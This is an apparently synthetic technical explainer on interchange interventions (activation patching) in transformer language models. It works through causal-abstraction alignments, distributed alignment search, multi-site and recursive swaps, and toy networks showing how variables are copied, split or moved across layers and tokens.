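# Interchange interventions that span several layers and token positions

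## Interchange interventions and the places in a transformer where they act

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its internal state with the state that part had on a different input, and lets the computation finish. If the output changes as a hypothesis about that part predicts, the result supports the hypothesis. Many researchers call this procedure activation patching, and it is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computation inside it. Most published experiments overwrite one place in the network at a time. If the quantity under study occupies several places, the experimenter has to overwrite all of them in the same run, which is called a joint intervention.

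Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues published early versions of interchange interventions for language models in 2020. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) built a general procedure around the method. The researcher writes down a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, searches for internal representations that could correspond to its variables, and tests each candidate with an interchange intervention. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) used gradient descent for part of the search. This work is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) restates most of the field's methods, including activation patching, in terms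 of this theory.

### The transformer as a causal graph

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream at that position. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this work, has 26 layers, and its residual stream vectors have 2,304 entries.

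Write $h(\ell,i)$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h(0,i)$ for the embedding of the token itself. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the update as

$$h(\ell,i) = h(\ell-1,i) + a(\ell,i) + m(\ell,i).$$

Attention computes the term $a(\ell,i)$ from the vectors $h(\ell-1,1),\dots,h(\ell-1,i)$, which are the vectors of the token itself and all earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network, computes the term $m(\ell,i)$, and its only input is the sum $h(\ell-1,i)+a(\ell,i)$ at the same position. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position.

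The vectors $h(\ell,i)$ form a causal graph, with a node for each vector and an arrow wherever one vector enters the formula for another. The residual connection is an arrow from each vector to the one above it at the same position. It carries the whole vector forward, because a layer can only add to what is already there. The MLP also acts within a single position. Only attention creates arrows between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its analysis of data flow in language models on this fact. (In hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers, the state-space layers also connect positions.) No arrow points from a later token to an earlier one or from a higher layer to a lower one.

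The residual stream is therefore the only channel between components at different layers and positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. An attention head, one of the several parallel units that make up a layer's attention, can use an earlier token's vector only as it stands at the head's own layer. If the earlier position acquires information at layer 10, a head at layer 3 cannot get it from there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a head may have to compute for itself what another position computes too late for the head to use.

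The place where one intervenes, usually called a site, is specified by a layer, a token position, a component (the residual stream, or the output of one attention head or MLP) and, where relevant, a subspace of the vector there. For a 40-token prompt, Gemma-2-2B has 1,040 residual-stream vectors after the embedding, not counting subspaces.

### One swap, worked by hand

The hypothesis is stated as a high-level model, a causal model of the task with human-readable variables. For four-option multiple-choice questions, *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), proposes a high-level model with two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter to print. This high-level model determines the position, a number from 1 to 4, from the text, and then determines the letter from the position. The hypothesis to test is that the network also determines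 a position before it retrieves a letter.

The following example adapts a prompt from *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026). The base input, which the network is processing, states that the sky is blue, asks for the colour of the sky and offers (A) red, (B) blue, (C) green and (D) yellow. The answer is B, in position 2 among the options. The source input, which supplies the values to copy in, states that a leaf is green and offers (P) white, (Q) black, (R) pink and (S) green. Its answer is S, in position 4.

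We first make the swap in the high-level model. We keep the base input, set the position to 4 and recompute whatever depends on it. The fourth letter in the base prompt is D, so the predicted output is D. This is a wrong answer about the sky, and it is informative because neither the base prompt nor the source prompt would produce it on its own. If we swap the letter variable instead, the output should be S, the letter in the source, even though the base prompt contains no option S.

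If the source had also used the letters A to D, the prediction would have been D for both swaps, and the experiment could not have distinguished the two variables. Mueller and colleagues therefore change the letters in some of their source inputs.

In the network, the experimenter has to pick a site, for example the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after layer 17. The experimenter runs the source input and stores that vector, then runs the base input up to the same point, replaces the base vector with the stored one, and runs the remaining layers. Every other token position keeps its base value at layer 17. An output of D is consistent with the hypothesis that this site holds the position. An output of S suggests that the vector already holds the letter by this depth. If the output stays B, the site either does not affect the answer or does not determine it alone.

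One pair of inputs proves little, so experimenters repeat the swap over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs $(b,s)$ and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which network and high-level model agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s) = H_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s)\big].$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s)$ is the network's output after the swap, $H_{\mathrm{swap}}(b,s)$ is the output the high-level model predicts, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise.

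Interchange intervention accuracy needs to be compared with both a chance baseline and the model's accuracy on the task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price lies between two bounds. Swapping activations along randomly chosen directions scored about 0.50 or 0.60, depending on the hypothesis, because a yes-or-no output often matches by chance. Alpaca solved only 85% of the problems, and a model that errs on the task will usually err under intervention too. Hypotheses in which the model checks the price against one or both bounds reached 0.85 or more, while two other hypotheses peaked near 0.72.

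The choice of pairs also matters, because when base and source have the same value of the variable, the predicted output is the base output, and a site with no role in the task passes every time. Chang and colleagues therefore report results on a small equality task separately for pairs that change the variable and pairs that don't. The network must also be able to do the task. Gemma-2-2B correctly answered every multiple-choice question in Mueller and colleagues' test set, but GPT-2 Small answered only 6% correctly, so it has no mechanism worth looking for.

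Interchange interventions can support a stronger claim than the older methods. Take the claim that a network has the concept "which option is correct". A probe, a classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, can show that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a small network in which a probe recovers information that has no effect on the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge care about what anyone concludes from the presence of information in a network. Good behaviour does not settle the question either, since a network can answer every question correctly and still have imperfect IIA (Stanford AI Lab blog). Such a network solves the task by some other route, which may fail on unfamiliar inputs. A safety auditor needs to know whether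 the network's answer depends on this internal quantity in the way the concept requires. An interchange intervention tests that dependence directly, though only on the pairs in the dataset.

### Swapping a subspace

The residual stream at the last token may carry the position, the letter and much other information, and swapping the whole vector replaces all of it at once. Mueller and colleagues found that full-vector swaps located their variables at some layers but did poorly on average, because both variables then correspond to the same set of features.

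Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, exchanges only a subspace. In the compact form that *ReFT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning through internal representations, gives for it, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h_{\mathrm{base}} + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_{\mathrm{source}} - R\,h_{\mathrm{base}}\right).$$

The vectors $h_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{source}}$, each with $d$ entries, are the site's values on the base and source inputs. $R$ is a matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns. Its rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so they span an $r$-dimensional subspace, and $R\,h$ gives the coordinates of $h$ within it. The bracket is the difference between source and base in those coordinates, and the transpose $R^{\top}$ maps that difference back to a vector with $d$ entries. After the update, the site has the source's value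 inside the subspace and the base's value in every direction perpendicular to it. When $r=d$, the update replaces the full base vector with the source vector.

A toy network from the 2023 paper shows why a subspace can succeed where single neurons fail. It takes two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

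$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Let the base input be (0, 1), which gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1), which gives (0.60, 1.28). The high-level variable is the value of the first input. Swapping it turns the base into "1 and 1", so the prediction is "true".

Copying only the first hidden unit gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". Copying only the second gives 0.94, which is also "false". The direction along which $x_1$ moves the hidden vector is $R = (0.94,\ 0.34)$. The base has coordinate 0 along $R$ and the source has coordinate 1, so the update adds $1 \times (0.94,\ 0.34)$ to the base. This yields (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88. The output is "true", as predicted, so the network does contain the variable, spread over both neurons.

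In a real model, nobody knows the right direction in advance. DAS starts from random rows, performs the swap on many training pairs, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to the high-level predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a small feed-forward network on the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same equality relation. They reached an IIA of 1.00 on the training pairs, compared with 0.60 for the best groups of neurons from an exhaustive search.

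### One layer, one token

DAS learns a direction within a site, but the experimenter still chooses the site, which is a particular layer and token. The standard test uses only one site. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched a single token position in BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, citing the size of the rotation matrix. The matrix grows with the square of the length of the vector it rotates. For one token of Alpaca it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million; for ten tokens rotated jointly it would have about 1.7 billion. Mueller and colleagues also fit each combination of layer and token separately and report the best one for each layer.

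In the sky example, the tokens around option B carry information about which option matches, and attention can bring that information to the last token at many different layers. A swap at the last token after layer 17 replaces only what has arrived by then. The option tokens keep their base values, so heads in later layers can still read from them and push the output back towards B. If the output is B, or IIA is mediocre, an experimenter cannot tell whether the site holds part of the variable or has nothing to do with it. Wu and colleagues warn more generally that a failure to find an alignment may be a failure of the search.

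Existing measurements suggest that this worry matters in practice. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the clean vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered only 8.7 of those points, and vectors at the prompt's last token in the final layers also had strong effects. In Alpaca, Wu and colleagues computed the IIA of the price-bound variables for each combination of layer and token, and found high scores in two separate corners of the grid with low scores between them. Because each cell was tested alone, these results don't show whether the two corners hold copies of one variable, different parts of it, or a value that the model moves from one to the other.

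Deciding between these readings requires swapping sets of sites. The resulting number of hypotheses is "astronomically large", according to the post from the Stanford AI Lab. The 1,040 vectors of a 40-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B already form more than half a million pairs.

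## What it means to align one variable with several sites

Before testing whether a variable occupies several places in a network, a researcher has to state that hypothesis precisely. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues state it using a definition they call an alignment. They treat the network and the high-level model as two causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, each with a range of values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. A variable's parents are the variables its mechanism depends on. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the rest unchanged.

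### The formal alignment

An alignment starts with a partition of the network's variables into cells. Each high-level variable $X$ has its own cell $\Pi_X$, which must contain at least one network variable. Another cell, $\Pi_\bot$, holds the network variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model, and it may be empty. The alignment also includes a map $\pi_X$ for each $X$, which takes the joint value of the variables in $\Pi_X$ and returns a value of $X$.

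For the multiple-choice task, a researcher might propose that the cell for the correct option's position contains five sites in Gemma-2-2B: the residual stream at the four option letters after layer 12, and the residual stream at the last token after layer 17. The map then takes these five vectors and returns a number from 1 to 4. If the text variable corresponds to the token embeddings and the letter variable to the printed output, the other 1,035 residual-stream vectors of a 40-token prompt go into the leftover cell.

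Neither the partition nor the maps refer to layers or token positions, so a cell can combine sites at different depths, and one member of a cell can even be an input to another. Geiger and colleagues give an example from outside neural networks using bubble sort, an algorithm that passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. In their causal model, each pass produces a new row of variables, one for each place in the list. For each place, they merge the variables from the second row to the last into a single cell. If we compare the rows to layers and the places to token positions, each cell runs through every layer at one position.

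The drawback of this merging is that it turns an acyclic model into a cyclic one, because each merged variable holds the whole history of one place in the list, and the histories of neighbouring places depend on each other. The same thing can happen in a transformer. Suppose the position variable has sites at the last token after layers 12 and 17, and the letter variable has a site at the same token after layer 15. Position and letter then affect each other, whereas the high-level model has an arrow only from position to letter. The alignment can still be correct, but only if changing the vector at layer 15 never changes the number that the position map returns.

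Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, state a condition on the graph that rules this out. They call a partition "simple" if, for each high-level variable, every path to its cell from another variable's cell starts in or passes through the cell of one of its parents. The partition just described is not simple, because the letter's site at layer 15 leads directly to the position's site at layer 17. They use conditions of this kind to characterise a stricter form of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the high-level model must match a piece of the low-level one. Ordinary abstraction only requires the results of interventions to match.

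### What the alignment predicts

An alignment is correct if interventions have matching results in both models. Write $L_i$ for the network under an intervention $i$, and let $\mathrm{Solve}$ list the values that all variables then take. Let $\tau$ translate the values of all cells into high-level values, and let $\omega$ translate the intervention itself. The requirement is

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

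Intervening on the network and then translating to the high-level model $H$ must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on $H$. Interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker test because it allows some mismatches and compares only outputs. A joint swap can therefore score 100% even if another variable's cell has the wrong value.

Geiger and colleagues define the translation $\omega$ only for interventions on complete cells. Overwriting three of the five position sites therefore has no counterpart in the high-level model, and the alignment can't be used to predict its effect. A swap at the last token alone tests a different alignment, whose cell contains only that site, so it can fail even when the five-site alignment is correct.

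Geiger and colleagues construct the map $\pi_X$ by running each input through both models and pairing the joint value of the cell with the value of $X$ on the same input. If two inputs produce the same joint value but different values of $X$, the alignment is wrong. The map is undefined for any joint value that no input produces, and an intervention can create such a value when the cell has several sites. Suppose an experimenter takes the vectors at the option letters from a prompt whose answer is in position 4, and the vector at the last token from a prompt whose answer is in position 1. In general no single prompt produces this combination, so the map assigns it no position and there is no prediction to test. All the sites of one cell therefore need to take their values from the same source input.

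The sites in the leftover cell recompute from the current values of their parents, so they can carry information from the base input around the cell that the experimenter overwrites. This causes no problem in a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the equality task. The first hidden layer has eight neurons, of which four form the cell for "the first pair is equal" and four the cell for "the second pair is equal". The whole second hidden layer is left over, but it reads only from those eight neurons, so no base information can bypass them.

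To align a variable with subspaces, Geiger and colleagues first apply an invertible change of coordinates, such as the rotation that distributed alignment search learns, and then partition the new coordinates. Lorenz and Tull also require the model to be acyclic in the new coordinates, so a rotation can mix two token positions at the same layer, but it can't mix a site with another site that depends on it. For example, suppose the network computes a number $b$ from a number $a$, and we change to the coordinates $a+b$ and $a-b$. Computing $a+b$ then requires $a$, which is half the sum of the two new coordinates, so $a+b$ depends on itself. Under this requirement, a cell can still contain one subspace at each of several layers. Geiger and colleagues allow cyclic models, but the equations of a cyclic model may have no solution.

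### Several sources in one run

The high-level model usually has more than one variable, and an experimenter may want to change two of them at once. In the equality task, suppose the base input has an equal first pair and an unequal second pair, so the answer is "false". If we copy the first variable from a source with an unequal first pair, the prediction becomes "true". If we also copy the second variable from another source with an equal second pair, the prediction goes back to "false". A network could match the prediction for the single swap and still fail to match it for the double swap.

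Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for any number of sources, each with its own non-overlapping set of target variables. Each target is set to the value it takes when the network runs on the corresponding source. The equality task has 81 inputs, since each of its four objects can have one of three shapes. This gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable with a single source, and 531,441 combinations with two sources. They verified in code that their hand-built network satisfies the abstraction condition on all the interventions the alignment covers.

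Lorenz and Tull separate the structure of such an intervention from the values it uses. They write $\mathrm{Inc}(S_1,\dots,S_n)$ for an operation that takes one base input and $n$ source inputs, and sets the variables in each $S_j$ to the values they have on the $j$-th source. The alignment turns this into an operation on the network,

$$\mathrm{Inc}(S_1,\dots,S_n) \;\longmapsto\; \mathrm{Inc}(\pi(S_1),\dots,\pi(S_n)),$$

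where $\pi(S_j)$ is the union of the cells of the variables in $S_j$. The abstraction holds if the two operations agree for every choice of disjoint sets and every choice of inputs. Stated this way, the hypothesis is a rule for turning a high-level intervention into a set of sites, and that set stays the same whichever source the experimenter picks. The rule doesn't fix the particular vectors. Thousands of prompts have their answer in position 4, and each gives different vectors at the five sites, but all of these swaps should have the effect of setting the position to 4.

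Lorenz and Tull also show how this condition is weaker than full causal abstraction. An interchange abstraction is a full abstraction restricted to the values that inputs actually produce, so it implies nothing about vectors outside that range.

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for interventions on neural networks that can run such experiments. Its parallel mode applies several interventions to the same base run. One example uses GPT-2 with the base "The capital of Spain is" and the sources "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter copies the residual stream at "language" from the first source and at "Italy" from the second, both at layer 3. The prompt should now behave like "The language of Italy is", and "Italian" does appear among the five most likely next words. This is a demonstration on a single prompt, with no accuracy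 figure for a dataset, so it is weak evidence about how GPT-2 represents either word.

### When one site lies downstream of another

If a cell contains two sites and one depends on the other, there is more than one way to intervene on both. For example, a toy network has two inputs, $a$ and $c$. Site A holds $a$, and site B, which is downstream of A, holds $b = a + c$. The output is $2a + b$, where the network reads $a$ from site A and $b$ from site B. The base input is $a=1$, $c=5$, and the source input is $a=3$, $c=7$.

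We hypothesize that the network has a variable for $a$. If we set $a$ to 3 and keep $c$ at 5 in the high-level model, the predicted output is $2 \times 3 + (3 + 5) = 14$. The table below compares this prediction with what happens in the network.

| Intervention | Site A | Site B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base run) | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Overwrite A and let B recompute | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Overwrite B only | 1 | 10 | 12 |
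| Overwrite A and B | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Keep A at its base value and give B the value it would have after a swap at A | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Overwriting A and letting B recompute gives the predicted output. Overwriting B too makes the result worse, because the source's value of B also contains the source's value of $c$, which isn't part of the variable. The output of 16 is what the network produces on the source input.

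By definition, an interchange intervention sets every site in the cell to its value from the unmodified source run, so putting B in the cell means overwriting B. An experimenter who wants B to recompute has to put it in the leftover cell. This choice is part of the hypothesis, because including the whole of site B amounts to claiming that B stores nothing else the output depends on. In a real network, an experimenter can often avoid the problem by swapping a subspace. If site B held $a$ and $c$ in separate directions and the network added them later, swapping only the direction for $a$ at both sites would give 14 again.

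The last row of the table shows a different kind of experiment. The value 8 at site B comes from a base run in which the experimenter has already overwritten A, not from the unmodified base run or the source run. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention because the copied values themselves result from an earlier interchange intervention. Such interventions can be nested to any depth.

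Path patching, a common method for studying connections between components, is a special case. The experimenter runs the base input with a "sender" set to its source value and certain other components held at their base values, and records the resulting value at a downstream "receiver". The experimenter then runs the base input again, setting only the receiver to the recorded value. The change in output measures how much of the sender's effect passes through the receiver. In the toy network, the full swap at A raises the output from 8 to 14, and the part that passes through B raises it from 8 to 10.

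The serial mode of pyvene carries out interventions of this recursive kind. Wu and colleagues copy the word "language" into "The capital of Italy is" at layer 3. At layer 10, they copy the last token's vector from this modified run into "The capital of Spain is". As in the parallel example, "Italian" is among the top five predictions. In the serial version, the network can combine the two words during the modified source run, rather than during the base run as the parallel version requires, so the base run may receive the finished answer.

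### What a later patch blocks

In a transformer, the effect of overwriting two sites also depends on what attention does between them. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the full residual-stream vector at one of the option letters after layer 17. Everything carried up through the layers at that position passes through this vector, so the swap completely blocks the direct path. But attention heads at later positions have already read from the option letter at layers 13 to 17, using the base run's vectors from after layers 12 to 16, and the swap doesn't change what they read.

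If the experimenter also overwrites the same position after layer 12, those heads read different values. Heads at layer 13 read the source vector, and heads at layers 14 to 17 read what the network computes from that vector and the rest of the base prompt. From layer 18 on, heads read vectors that build on the source vector from layer 17. The only difference between swapping at layer 17 and swapping at both layers is what attention carries to later positions in layers 13 to 17.

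No positions follow the last token of the prompt, so every path from that token after layer 12 to the next-token prediction runs through the same token after layer 17. Once the experimenter has overwritten the layer-17 vector at full width, swaps at lower layers of the last token can't affect the prediction. Swapping ten full-width residual-stream sites at the last token is therefore equivalent to swapping only the highest one. This is no longer true if the swaps cover only subspaces, because the rest of the vector still carries the effects of lower swaps upward.

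MLP and attention outputs behave differently from the residual stream because each is a separate term in the sum that forms it. Overwriting the MLP output at layer 17 therefore leaves the MLP output at layer 12 in place. When Wu and colleagues reproduced Meng and colleagues' factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, they restored the residual stream one layer at a time but restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten consecutive layers. Each window is a joint intervention across ten layers at a single token, and each of the ten outputs can contribute to the result.

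### Adding a difference instead of overwriting

Many experiments add a vector to a site instead of replacing its value. With one site, the two operations are identical when the added vector is the source vector minus the base vector, since adding this difference to the base gives the source. With sites stacked across several layers, the two operations are no longer equivalent.

Suppose that the difference between source and base at one token position is the same vector $d$ after each of four successive layers. An experimenter adds $d$ after each of these layers, and the network carries each shift forward unchanged. Let $\delta_k$ be the total shift after the $k$-th addition, relative to the unmodified base run. The residual stream keeps what is already there, so

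$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + d, \qquad \delta_0 = 0,$$

and the total shift is $d$, then $2d$, $3d$ and finally $4d$. Overwriting gives a shift of exactly $d$ after every layer, because each overwrite discards whatever has arrived from below. Someone who intends to copy the source's value but adds the difference at each layer ends up with a vector four times as far from the base as the source is.

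In a real network, the attention and MLP outputs will change in response to the shift, and the total may be larger or smaller than $4d$. Dividing $d$ by four gives the correct total after the fourth layer, but the components in between receive shifts of only $d/4$, $d/2$ and $3d/4$, which may be too weak to have their full effect. If the network carries the shift forward unchanged, adding $d$ once, after the first of the four layers, reproduces the source's value at all four.

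The same issue affects subspace swaps. Distributed alignment search also adds the difference between source and base to the base vector, but only within the subspace. When a swap further upstream has already changed the site, "the base vector" is ambiguous. If it means the site's current value in the modified run, the update sets the subspace coordinates to their source values, as intended. If the experimenter computes the difference from the unmodified base run and adds it to the current value, the shifts accumulate as in the example above. If the experimenter computes the difference from the unmodified base vector and also adds it to that vector, the subspace coordinates are correct, but the update erases the earlier swap's changes in all other directions.

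Accumulation is sometimes acceptable. Wu and colleagues steer a small story-writing model, TinyStories-33M, by adding 0.3 times the word embedding for "happy" or "sad" to the MLP output at every layer. If the layers carry these additions forward unchanged, the residual stream has gained 1.2 times the embedding after four layers. The aim is to change the story's tone, so the exact size of the shift matters little.

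Geiger and colleagues explain why steering can't replace interchange interventions, which have a different aim. Steering can push a vector to values that no input would produce. It can even change the output through a vector that has the same value on every input. An interchange intervention on such a vector has no effect, because the copied value is identical to the one it replaces. Successful steering therefore shows that the network can be controlled at a site, but the network itself may never use that site to represent the variable.

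### Pairing positions between two prompts

So far, each site in the base run has had an obvious counterpart in the source run. This is the case when both prompts have the same number of tokens and the same structure. When they differ in length, the experimenter has to specify a pairing, which is a function $p$ that assigns to each overwritten base position $i$ a position $p(i)$ in the source. The swap at layer $\ell$ is then

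$$h_{\mathrm{base}}(\ell, i) \leftarrow h_{\mathrm{source}}(\ell, p(i)).$$

In pyvene, the user gives the pairing explicitly. For instance, the pair (6, 3) means the library reads from step 6 of the source and writes to step 3 of the base. A single number applies to both.

A sensible pairing matches positions by their role in the prompt. The last token of the base goes with the last token of the source, and the letter of the second option in the base goes with the letter of the second option in the source, wherever these tokens appear. For a cell with several sites, the pairing is part of the hypothesis, so the joint swap can fail if the experimenter pairs the option letters incorrectly, even when the cell contains exactly the right sites. Each position should also have the same partner at every layer, or the swap will combine vectors from tokens that play different roles.

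Tokens that play the same role in two prompts can't always be paired one to one, because a name may take three tokens in one prompt and one in the other. Experimenters can pair just the last tokens of the two names, which ignores anything stored at the other tokens, or restrict the dataset to prompts that match token for token. HyperDAS, an automated search method, learns the pairing from data. Even when the pairing is correct, the copied vector may still contain information about its old position in models such as GPT-2, which add a position embedding to each token's embedding.

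### Sets that guarantee the source's output

Adding more sites to an intervention does not always make the test stricter. If the set of sites is large enough, the network will produce the source's output regardless of the hypothesis. This follows from the definition of a causal model.

Suppose a base and a source prompt have the same number of tokens, and let $S$ be a separating set, meaning a set of sites that every path from an input token to the output passes through. If we overwrite every site in $S$ at full width with its value from the source run, the network's output equals its output on the source.

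To prove this, we call a variable "cut off" if every path to it from an input token passes through $S$, where a path includes its endpoints. We go through the variables in the order the network computes them and show that each cut-off variable has its source value in the modified run.

- If the variable belongs to $S$, the experimenter has given it its source value.
- If it does not belong to $S$, it cannot be an input token, because the token by itself would be a path that avoids $S$. The network therefore computes it from its parents. Each parent is also cut off, since a path that reached the parent without passing through $S$ would continue to the variable itself. The parents come earlier in the order, so they already have their source values. The same mechanism applied to the same values gives the same result as in the source run.

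We assume the output is cut off, so it has its source value. The proof does not use the high-level model or anything the network has learned.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a related idea from causal mediation analysis. They call a hidden vector a complete mediator if replacing it alone has the same effect on the output as replacing the whole input. A separating set always has this property because of the shape of the graph.

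The simplest separating set in a transformer is the residual stream at all positions after one layer. Every path from the embeddings to the output crosses that layer, so swapping all 40 vectors after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B makes the network continue the source prompt. In the sky example, the output would be S, the source's answer. The test would therefore support a hypothesis about the letter variable, which predicts S, and reject the hypothesis about the position variable, which predicts D. Only pairs whose predicted output differs from the source's answer can reveal that a set is too wide.

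Separating sets can also extend over many layers, which makes them harder to recognise. A set that overwrites the residual stream at one layer per token position is separating if that layer never decreases from left to right, because information moves only upward and to the right. A path that leaves a position below its chosen layer arrives at the next position at or below that position's chosen layer, so it must still pass through an overwritten site. For example, overwriting the first 39 positions after layer 10 and the last position after layer 17 guarantees the source's output. Reversing the two layers removes this guarantee, because heads at the last token can then read base information from the other positions at layers 11 to 17, after the last token's own swap at layer 10.

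The guarantee requires even fewer sites when the prompts share some tokens. A token that is the same in both prompts has the same embedding in both runs, so only paths from tokens that differ have to pass through the set. If base and source differ only from the 30th token onwards, overwriting the last 11 positions after a single layer is enough.

Overwriting a set of component outputs can have the same effect. At the last token, Gemma-2-2B's attention and MLP layers add 52 outputs to the embedding. If an experimenter overwrites all 52 with their source values and both prompts end with the same token, every term in the sum has its source value, so the model gives the source's answer. Whether a set of full-width sites is separating depends only on the graph and on which tokens differ, so a researcher can check this before running the network.

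## How a variable comes to be copied, split or passed along across tokens and layers

A network can spread a variable over several sites in at least three ways. It can store the whole value at two sites, split the value between two sites, or store it at one site and later move it to another. Single-site patches give different results in each case, and toy networks small enough to check by hand show why.

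### Three toy networks

Each toy network has a variable $X$, two sites A and B, and an output that should equal $X$. For pairs in which base and source have different values of $X$, we patch A, B or both and count how often the output equals the source's value.

In the copied network, $X$ is 0 or 1, both sites hold it, and the output is 1 if either site holds a 1. If the base value is 0 and the source value is 1, patching site A changes the output to 1, as predicted. If the base value is 1 and the source value is 0, site B still holds a 1, so the output stays 1. Patching one site therefore succeeds in one of these two cases, while patching A and B together succeeds in both.

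In the split network, $X$ is a number from 0 to 3, written in binary. Site A holds the first digit, site B holds the second, and the output is the number they form. If the values are uniform, there are 4 × 3 = 12 equally likely base-source pairs with different values. After a patch at A, site B keeps the base's second digit, so the output is correct only if base and source share that digit. Each base value has one such partner (0 goes with 2, and 1 with 3), so the patch succeeds in 4 of the 12 cases, or 1/3. The joint patch again succeeds in all cases.

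In the passed-along network, site A is an entity token, such as a name, and site B is the last token of the prompt. The entity token holds $X$, an attention head in layer 6 copies it to the last token, and the output depends only on the last token after layer 10. A patch at the entity token always succeeds before layer 6 and never afterwards. A patch at the last token never succeeds before layer 6 and always does afterwards.

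| Network | Patch A only | Patch B only | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1/2 | 1/2 | all |
| Split | 1/3 | 1/3 | all |
| Passed along, patch after layer 3 | all | none | all |
| Passed along, patch after layer 8 | none | all | all |

If we also counted pairs with equal values, the 1/2 would rise to 3/4 and the 1/3 to 1/2, even though the networks would be the same. Whether the joint patch works in the passed-along network also depends on which layers we patch. If we patch the entity token after layer 8 and the last token after layer 3, the joint patch fails every time, because the head in layer 6 still reads the base value and writes it to the last token.

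These success rates can't identify the case on their own, because they depend on how the network reads the sites. Suppose it keeps three copies of $X$ and follows the majority. One patch then never succeeds, and two patches always do. In a split network with $k$ binary digits at $k$ sites, a patch on $m$ of them succeeds in a share

$$\frac{2^m-1}{2^k-1}$$

of the pairs with different values. With ten digits, patching five sites succeeds in 3% of cases and patching nine in only 50%. Both networks can therefore show almost nothing until the patch covers most of the set.

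Recording the wrong answers gives more information than recording only whether each patch succeeded. In the copied network, a failed patch always leaves the base value in place, but in the split network, half of the failures produce a number that neither run contains. For example, if the base value is 0 (00) and the source value is 3 (11), patching A gives 2 (10).

### When one site is enough

Of the three networks, the passed-along network is the only one in which a single patch always succeeds, for a reason that applies more generally. Let $b$ be the base input, and let $c$ be an input identical to $b$ except that the variable has its source value. For the prompt about the colour of the sky, $c$ could swap "blue" and "yellow", which moves the correct option from position 2 to position 4.

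We say that a path through the network's causal graph carries the variable if it starts at a token where $b$ and $c$ differ and every connection along it affects the node it leads to. If every path that carries the variable to the output runs through the same site, then patching that site with its value on $c$ makes the network produce its output on $c$.

The proof is the same as for separating sets, but considers only the carrying paths. Every variable whose carrying paths all run through the site gets its value from $c$, and the output is one of these variables. Variables that no carrying path reaches have the same value on $b$ and $c$ anyway.

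What happens to a variable after the patched site does not affect whether the patch succeeds. Suppose we add to the copied network an earlier site R that holds $X$ and supplies both copies. A patch at R changes both copies and succeeds in every pair, and the same extension works for the split network. In a transformer, a patch at one token after layer 2 can therefore succeed even if the value is spread over ten tokens by layer 20. The success shows that the variable passed through the patched site, but not where it is in later layers.

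The rule gives only a sufficient condition. A site that some carrying paths avoid can still pass the test on some pairs, as each copy does when the base value is 0. The condition on the value is also hard to meet, because a source prompt usually differs from the base in other ways, so its full vector may bring in information that $c$ would not have.

Some sites satisfy the condition on paths trivially. The last token's vector after the final layer lies on every path to the output, and Meng and colleagues note that restoring this vector recovers the original prediction completely. If $b$ and $c$ differ in a single token, that token's embedding also lies on every carrying path. Intervening at either site reveals nothing about the computation in between. In the sky example, $b$ and $c$ differ at two option tokens, so no single embedding is enough. A single site in the middle of the network is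 enough only if the model gathers the relevant information there.

### Following a value from token to token

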